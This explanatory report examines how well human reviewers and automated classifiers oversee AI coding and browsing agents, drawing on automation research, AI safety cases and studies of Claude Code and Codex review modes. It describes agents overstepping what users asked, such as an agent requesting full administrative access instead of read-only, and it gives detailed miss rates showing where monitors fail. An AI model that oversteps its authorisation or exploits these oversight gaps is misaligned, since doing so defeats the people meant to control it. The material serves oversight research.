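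User confirmations have remained part of OpenAI's safety documents. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists a section on confirmations during computer use next to one on avoiding accidental destruction of data. Avoiding destruction supports a different kind of argument, since a model that rarely tries to destroy data is safer even when nobody is watching. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra makes this kind of argument when it reports that, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. In the formula this is a lower p. A developer with good evidence for a low p needs to assume less about the user, but a high confirmation rate doesn't show how the agent behaves once the user turns confirmations off.

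The table sets out the premises in these documents and the increases in autonomy that would make them false.

| Document | Premise | Stated or implied | Change that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case | People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm | Stated, in the diagram | Wider permissions, if one accepted change can then do severe harm |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | People check the model at least as closely as they check employees | Implied | Fewer approval steps; longer unattended runs; more output per reviewer |
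| Operator card | The user can intervene before an action takes effect | Stated | A setting that lets the agent proceed without an answer |
| Operator card | The user notices the mistake when asked | Implied | More confirmations per user, or longer tasks that the user has not followed |
| ChatGPT agent card | The user supervises the agent on sensitive sites | Stated as an intention | Removal of watch mode; unattended runs on those sites |

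### A procedure for finding the premise

The same approach works for other safety arguments, including internal ones such as the hypothetical company's. It has four steps:

1. Draw the system, including its people.
2. For each claim, ask what would stop a bad action.
3. Write the answer down as a premise that could be false.
4. List the defeaters of that premise.

For the first step, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* provides a system model with eleven components. These include the AI model, the software that assembles prompts, the agent's memory, access controls, the gateway to its tools, monitors, logs and the people who respond to incidents. Google DeepMind's tests mainly covered the AI model. The reviewers also distinguish three human roles: setting the task, examining outputs or alerts, and having the power to block an action, revoke access or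 switch the system off. At the hypothetical company, a single developer has all three roles. During a night run, the developer has still set the task, but nobody is filling the other two roles. This gap is easier to see in a drawing than in a paragraph about "developer oversight".

The second step is to follow a bad action through the drawing, such as a command from the agent that would erase the repository's history. If no deny rule matches the command, the developer is the last safeguard. Another way to find reliance on human review is to cross out the person and check whether the conclusion still follows. In the Google DeepMind case, crossing out the overseers removes the reason for the stealth threshold. In the Operator case, it leaves a model that made five irreversible or possibly severe mistakes in 100 tasks.

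It helps to work out possible routes to severe harm before reading the developer's own account of what might go wrong. The reviewers did this so that Google DeepMind's list would not limit what they thought of. This led them to routes that need no stealth, such as an employee mistakenly giving an agent too many permissions.

The third step requires a claim specific enough to be shown false. "Appropriate human oversight is in place" is too vague for that. A better version is "A developer reads every command that changes data before it runs, and refuses at least 80% of the harmful ones," which is false if even one command that changes data runs under a saved approval or overnight with no developer reading it.

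Finally, the reviewers list defeaters for the claim that oversight works: tired overseers, slow approvals, too little context to tell scheming from normal behaviour, blind spots in monitoring, and layers of protection that fail together. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for recording each defeater, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. The card covers what the doubt is, how it came up, who raised it and when, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, and how the organisation will deal with it.

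For the coding agent, a card might record that a security engineer's audit in March found saved approvals for database commands on six developers' machines. It would list the database tool as the affected part and explain that the safety case assumes somebody reads each of these commands. The response might be to delete the saved approvals and forbid new ones. The card would also state the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping rejected defeaters too, with the reasons for rejecting them. A defeater dismissed because "the agent has no access to live data" becomes relevant again if the agent gets that access. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet studied whether the cards help engineers find more problems.

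Outsiders can often identify a human-review premise from public documents, but they can rarely check whether it is true. To do so, Barrett and colleagues ask for example logs, monitor outputs, near misses and evidence that the controls were in use, so the developer's cooperation matters. The closest precedents they name are METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues note that their own contact with the developer was more limited.

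There is little evidence yet on how reliably the procedure works. One team applied its version to one safety case, with no second team for comparison, and deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. This counteracts the developer's bias towards its own argument, but it may also lead reviewers to overrate weak objections. Many of the doubts had already come up in the unstructured first reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them, so the reader's experience may matter as much as the method. Four person-months is also a long time for a team that changes its agent's settings every week. But the reviewers say that with closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case over gaps they found very early and asked for the missing information before doing the detailed work.

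## What research on automation found about people as monitors

So far the catch rate d has been an assumption. For more than seventy years, psychologists and engineers have studied how well people watch machines that mostly work, in cockpits, control rooms and, more recently, cars. Most of this research predates AI agents, so it doesn't measure what share of bad commands the hypothetical company's developers will catch, but it helps explain why a careful person's catch rate falls.

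### The work that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The five-page article makes an argument and reports no experiment. Bainbridge observes that designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that both are harder than they look.

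Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with few moves and brings the output smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The machine also tends to hand over control when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

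Operators who take over also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work has not had that preparation.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. A developer gets through about 110 prompts in that time at the median pace Hossain and colleagues measured for a conventional prompt. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the company's illustrative figures, about nine in ten of those half-hours contain no harmful action.

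Watching a dial is only loosely comparable to answering a prompt, because a prompt requires a response. But having to respond doesn't guarantee attention. Plants have tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also sees a contradiction in the job itself. A company installs automatic control because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If a person must check the details, Bainbridge concludes, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A company that slowed its coding agent to the speed at which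 a person can read its work would lose much of the agent's benefit.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less when it usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

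For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

The researchers also tested people whose only task was monitoring. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so this result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit. It suggests that complacency depends on competing work as well as on trust in the machine. Developers who supervise a coding agent usually have competing work, because the agent is supposed to free them for other tasks.

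The experiment compared steady with changing reliability in a simulator, so the 20-minute figure may not apply in other settings. The more useful lesson for a safety case is that a person's attention can decline within a single session, even when the machine and the instructions stay the same. A company that measures its developers' catch rate in a ten-minute test might therefore overestimate their catch rate in longer sessions.

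### More automation and worse recovery

If people check less when a machine does more, they should cope worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a version of this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation.

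A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on how automation affects people's performance. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). More automation generally helped routine performance, with an average tau of 0.51 over 16 experiments. Nine experiments also measured performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. In those cases, people tended to do worse the more automation they had been using, with an average of −0.34. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation, with an average of −0.29 over 11 experiments.

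These figures show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a company can't convert them into a catch rate. The result for breakdowns is also fairly weak statistically. Its p-value of 0.031 comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Taking over after a breakdown also differs from reading an approval prompt, because the person already knows that the machine has failed. A developer reading a prompt has to notice that something is wrong. The measure of awareness is closer to the developer's situation because it included errors such as following the automation's incorrect advice.

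The researchers found the largest trade-off when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments crossed this line, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The average tau in those two was −0.90, which is much less reliable than it looks because there were so few experiments and the participants in both were students. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of what is going on. A coding agent that proposes commands has already crossed this line, even if a developer approves every one, because the developer only accepts or refuses the agent's choice.

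### Does the effect apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, accept that the 2014 results may be useful for simple tasks, but doubt that they apply to complex work. Only 4 of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. When Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four, they found little sign of a consistent effect:

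- Airline pilots performed better in routine conditions with more automation.
- Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, including performance after a breakdown.
- Military personnel did worse with more automation in one experiment, and showed no effect in another.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale plant simulator. When the operators' procedures were more automated, their routine performance and workload did not change, and their awareness of the situation improved.

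This is good evidence against the idea that automation always makes people lose track. It is much weaker evidence about failures, because Jamieson and Skraaning's table has no result for the nuclear operators after a breakdown. Of the five experiments with people who were not students, only the one with air traffic controllers has such a result. Neither the table nor the student experiments can therefore show how well professionals recover when automation fails.

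Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and concluded that the trade-off was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test and that its simulation, measures and results limited how much it could show. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

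Research on partly automated cars is also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Results also differed on whether drivers look away from the road more under partial automation.

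It isn't obvious whether software developers are more like the students or the nuclear operators. Developers know their own code well, but few have any training in supervising a machine, and nobody licenses them to do it. A developer's expertise may also vary from one command to the next. So a company can't rely on the nuclear results just because its developers are professionals.

### Loss of skill

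Operators can overcome complacency by paying attention again, but that won't restore skills they have lost. Bainbridge explains that knowledge of a process fades without use because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She reports a concern that automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

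*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the same concern to AI. It cites studies in which sustained use of AI was associated with weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise patterns that reveal mistakes. People who learn a new task with AI may never build the expertise needed to supervise it. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially slightly outside their own field.

Some of this evidence is less relevant to oversight. For example, the review cites initial findings that people who write essays with language models have lower brain connectivity, but connectivity doesn't measure whether a person can spot an error. Studies provide stronger evidence of skill loss when they test people without the AI on the same task they used to do with it.

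Skill loss would be hard for the company to see in its records. A developer who has stopped writing database commands may approve them as quickly as before, and the settings file and approval log would look the same.

### Which part of the check each effect weakens

Complacency, bias, fatigue and skill loss can all lead a developer to approve a bad command, but they have different causes and affect different parts of the formula for expected harm, N · p · (1 − c·d) · S.

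| Effect | What changes in the person | Typical cause | Term it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Checks a system less because it usually works | Steady performance and competing tasks | c if the person is free not to look; d if the person must answer a prompt |
| Automation bias | Follows the system's output instead of looking for evidence | A ready-made answer | d |
| Approval fatigue | Examines each request less carefully | A large number of requests | d, which falls as N rises |
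| Skill loss | Can no longer recognise a harmful action | A long time without practice | d, even with full attention |

Complacency can lower either c or d, depending on the form of oversight. A developer who watches the agent work and can interrupt it can also stop looking, so fewer actions get any review and c falls. With approval prompts, the developer still has to answer, so c stays the same and d falls.

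Automation bias is probably most harmful when the agent makes a plausible mistake, such as misreading the task. A developer who follows the agent's explanation, instead of looking for independent evidence that might reveal the mistake, will misread the task in the same way. Bias therefore makes the person's errors more correlated with the agent's.

A measure that helps with one effect may do nothing for another or make it worse. For example, showing developers fewer prompts may reduce fatigue, but it also gives them less practice at judging commands, which may speed up the loss of skill.

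### Which remedies work

In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, and they noticed them very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Each finding supports a remedy, but the second is expensive because the company has to pay a developer to review full-time.

Varying an agent's reliability is difficult outside a laboratory, because companies don't want to make their agents worse on purpose, even for ten minutes at a time. Bainbridge warns against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. A company could instead plant harmless test commands among the real ones, as some researchers have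 done with coding agents.

Practice is the usual answer to skill loss. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She did not test these proposals. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be to have developers write some of their own database commands each week.

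Letting people see the automation fail during training may also help. Earlier research had found that such training affects how they work with the automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included it, so prepared operators might do better than those results suggest. The meta-analysis also found no effect of clearer displays, though it included too few experiments to rule one out.

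Bainbridge would rely mainly on automatic alarms, rather than a person, to detect rare faults, although somebody must then notice if the alarms stop working. Where stopping is simple and does little harm, she recommends that the system shut itself down automatically. Stopping a coding agent usually loses little more than time, so automatic shutdown suits it better than an aircraft in flight, which must be kept stable. She advises against building a system whose failures develop within seconds and have unacceptable consequences if nobody can make the automatic response reliable.

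## How well people check the actions of AI agents

Research on cockpits and control rooms suggests that developers will miss some of an agent's harmful commands, but it doesn't show how many. Several groups have measured this directly by giving people an AI agent to oversee and counting the mistakes they stopped. The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace the user as the default reviewer of commands on several subscription plans.

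### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

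The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With so many testers, the sampling error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
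|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks stop 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the automated check stops alone. If the two checks were independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%. They stopped 6 (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the automated check blocked. The commands that the automated check missed apparently looked harmless to people too. Strigini and colleagues modelled this kind of correlated error in cancer screening.

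The hypothetical company's coding agent attempts 10 harmful actions a month. If the company's developers reviewed every action but caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers did, 8.6 would get through. That catch rate is far below the 90% that the company assumed and the 80% that it needs. The automated check alone would let 1.1 through at its measured rate, and both checks together would let through about 1.0.

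Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, since people who approve without reading get through prompts faster. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group. For a safety case, the low initial rate matters more than the decline, because even early in a session testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

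### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer prompts let the agent work longer without interruption. It published the experiment in a product announcement without fully describing the method. Still, a vendor recorded the responses, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to come from small choices in the analysis. The more serious doubts are about what the experiment compared.

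The testers didn't own the code and had nothing to lose, so a developer who could lose a week of uncommitted work might read more carefully. But other features of the study probably made the task easier than real work. People tend to take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like reasonable steps. The figure for real developers could therefore be higher or lower.

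The classifier probably also did better because the danger was obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the experiment.

No group of testers was trained, warned that dangerous commands might appear, or told to review every prompt carefully, and this is the biggest gap for a safety case. The experiment tested what Anthropic wanted to know, whether its check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, but it didn't measure what a company could achieve with trained reviewers. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

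A company that relies on developers' ordinary habits should treat 13.6% as a warning about its own catch rate, while a company that trains its reviewers would have to measure its reviewers' catch rate.

### What approval rates reveal

Most companies have logs of approvals but don't run experiments on their developers. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, then in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. It argues that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex.

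The approval rate can't show whether that is true. Most prompts are for safe commands, which a careful reviewer should approve. If 1 in 1,000 of the company's commands is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, more than Claude Code's users do. Somebody who refused 3% of commands at random would match the users' approval rate but stop only 3% of the harmful ones. To measure what share of harmful commands its developers catch, the company has to know which commands were harmful, for example by planting some itself.

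### People whose main task is to judge the agent

Independent experiments have found higher catch rates than Anthropic did. Volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the interface. Most of the difference came from information that the conventional prompt left out. Showing the exact command alone raised the share refused from 45.0% to 56.7%.

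More information had drawbacks. Volunteers with the fullest interface approved 85.8% of legitimate requests, compared with 91.7% for the conventional prompt, and their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers with the fullest interface still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as those who saw the facts in a plain log.

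Users' complaints suggest that missing information is also a problem outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds 31 that involve approval prompts showing a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

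Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of controlling it:

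- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the 7 unrequested ones.
- People who saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged blocked 53.9%.
- People who set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

The AI model flagged all 7 unrequested actions, so every one that went through in its group was approved by a person. People in that group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but did not block more unrequested actions. In the group with rules, people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked every unrequested action they covered. Despite these differences, people in all three groups reported similarly high feelings of control, so asking developers whether oversight feels adequate would provide poor evidence for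 a safety case.

An unrequested action can be harmless. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad it did. Only about a fifth of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people kept the agent to its task, which overlaps only partly with how often they prevented harm.

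| Experiment | People | What they were doing | Unsafe or unrequested share of prompts | Share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | Coding, with prompts along the way | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | Judging requests | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest interface | 20 volunteers | Judging requests | 50% | 75.8% |
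| Yan, every action | 34 people outside software | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% |
| Yan, flagged actions only | 44 people outside software | Supervising an assistant | 70% | 53.9% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But the people who did better had no other work to do and saw bad requests often, while Anthropic's testers had code to write and saw one bad command. This fits the flight-simulator finding that people notice failures efficiently when monitoring is their only job. Developers at work are more like Anthropic's testers, and they see harmful commands even less often.

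### Whether fewer prompts would help

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how the number of actions sent for review affects safety when the reviewer gets tired. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that fixed number was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

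More oversight made the simulated system less safe, but only because Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue. He acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures the pattern in real reviewers.

Anthropic's figures of 17% and 5% give a rough idea of what such a study might find, and suggest that real reviewers start much further from a perfect catch rate. If the company's tired developers answer every prompt and catch 5% of harmful actions, 9.5 of 10 get through. If removing a random half of the prompts restores the catch rate to 17%, about 9.2 get through. Even if the remaining prompts include all ten harmful actions, 8.3 get through. Having fewer prompts may be worthwhile for the developers' sake, but on these numbers it would not support the human-review premise unless the company also improved the prompts or the reviewers.

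### Watching an agent at work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested oversight in which people were not asked to approve each action. GUI agents operate websites through the screen, as a person would, and dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The supervisors watched recordings, which they could pause, and skipped a task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

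Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 sites, equally often on 4 and less often on 2. The simple average of their success rates was 85%, compared with 72% for people working alone. Much of the improvement came from Operator, which had avoided 11 of the manipulations on its own in an earlier phase and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Supervisors did worst on those 5 sites, with success rates from 25% to 82%, though they still did better than people working alone on 4 of them.

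The supervisors' attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. One said that the agent had clicked on a product and he "did not even see other ones". People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Supervisors often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't recognised the manipulation.

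Only about 11 people supervised each site, so one or two of them could change a result by 10 or 20 percentage points. The evidence modestly supports the premise that an attentive person stops an agent that visibly departs from what they expect, but it is much weaker for harm that looks like part of the task. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, also found that people were widely susceptible to deception by a compromised agent.

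Little is known about how well developers monitor agents in real time in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions they stopped. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, whose tasks were small enough that they didn't have to monitor the agent in real time.

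### Plans and checkpoints

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans. People evidently engage with plans more than with single commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted.

However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show how often people notice a dangerous plan. None of these experiments tested how many people would find a harmful step planted in a plan. Even a perfect review of a plan would miss a harmful command that the plan never mentioned. Plan approval is therefore reasonable evidence that the developer agreed to the approach, but very little evidence that the agent will not destroy data while following it.

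Agents can also pause for confirmation in the middle of a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses when to pause so as to minimise the expected total time. Checking after every step wastes time on confirmations, while checking only at the end lets an early error spoil all the later work. The model calculates the best checkpoints from the agent's chance of error at each step and the time people need to confirm a result, find an error and have the agent redo the work.

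The researchers tested the model on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5% less time, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but made tasks about 4.5% slower when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

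These results cover time and preference, not harm. The model has no term for the chance that a user looks at an error and misses it, so it effectively assumes that users catch every error at each checkpoint. If they do, checkpoints limit how far an error can spread. To use the model for safety, a company would have to add its measured catch rate and give irreversible actions more weight than lost minutes.

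### Checking the finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how well programmers review an agent's finished code. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect, such as a mistake on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

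Participants easily identified the visible failures but fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though the advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants missed a defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A company that wants evidence of careful review would learn more from how long developers spend on each change than from how confident they say they are.

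Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them their first results. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen attention, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies should not expect much from reminding developers of the danger once a year.

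Longer logs won't necessarily help people catch an agent's errors. In three user studies described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when the display listed and summarised the agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues note that a redesigned display from the same research helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

Reviewing an agent's finished work is good evidence against failures that show up in tests but weak evidence against mistakes that look plausible. It can also miss harm the agent did while working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer could review every line of a change correctly and still not learn that the agent had deleted a table of customer records while writing it.

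## Removing approval prompts and putting an automated check in their place

When developers miss most of the dangerous commands they review, a company can try to improve their reviewing or have software do it. Anthropic chose software for Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's proposed commands and the developer normally sees no prompt.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages. According to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default*, the company first announced the mode in March 2026 as an option that users had to switch on. On August 7, it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and Hall's *PSA* (2026), on the news site 9to5Mac, confirmed the switch on August 14. Enterprise customers initially kept the old default so that their administrators could review the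 change. On October 22, Anthropic added that most Claude apps would get the same default from the following week. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but runs launched by a script, with no user interface, still started in manual mode.

Anthropic did not override defaults that an administrator had set. But if the hypothetical company was on the Team plan and had set no default, then on August 14 its premise that a developer approves every command became false for every new session, without anyone there deciding on the change.

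### How auto mode decides

The permission rules still apply first. Read-only tools and commands that match a narrow allow rule run without going to the classifier. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let almost any program run, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the riskiest commands. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, since a developer can review them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

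Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, because they could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about apparent attempts to hijack it.

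The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. More than twenty default rules cover dangers such as destroying data, weakening security and sending information to outsiders. Authorisation is often harder to judge. In one case at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the command because the role gave far more access than the engineer had requested.

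When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if it has no user interface. In Anthropic's test on ordinary work, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so three blocks in a row would rarely happen by chance. They usually mean that the agent keeps trying something the rules prohibit, or that the rules don't suit the task.

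### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can run commands without asking. When it needs something outside the sandbox, such as network access, it must request approval. Auto-review sends that request to a separate AI agent instead of the user. The product documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

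Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and requested approval for 720. Auto-review approved 713 requests and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found another way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
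|---|---|---|
| Actions that need no review | Read-only tools, narrow allow rules, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When it stops | Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
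| What happens then | Manual approvals return | Codex interrupts the turn |
| Share of overstepping actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

The two companies disagree about what information an automated reviewer should get. Auto-review sees the results of earlier actions, so it can check whether the agent created a file it wants to delete. Anthropic found that its classifier was worse at spotting overstepping actions when it also received the agent's messages and results. Each company tested its own design on its own cases, so the miss rates don't show which approach is better.

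OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that its employees had approved. The feature therefore rarely blocks requests that employees would approve, but this rate is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that a person's high approval rate is weak evidence of careful review. The 9.7% miss rate is more informative about safety.

### How often the checks fail

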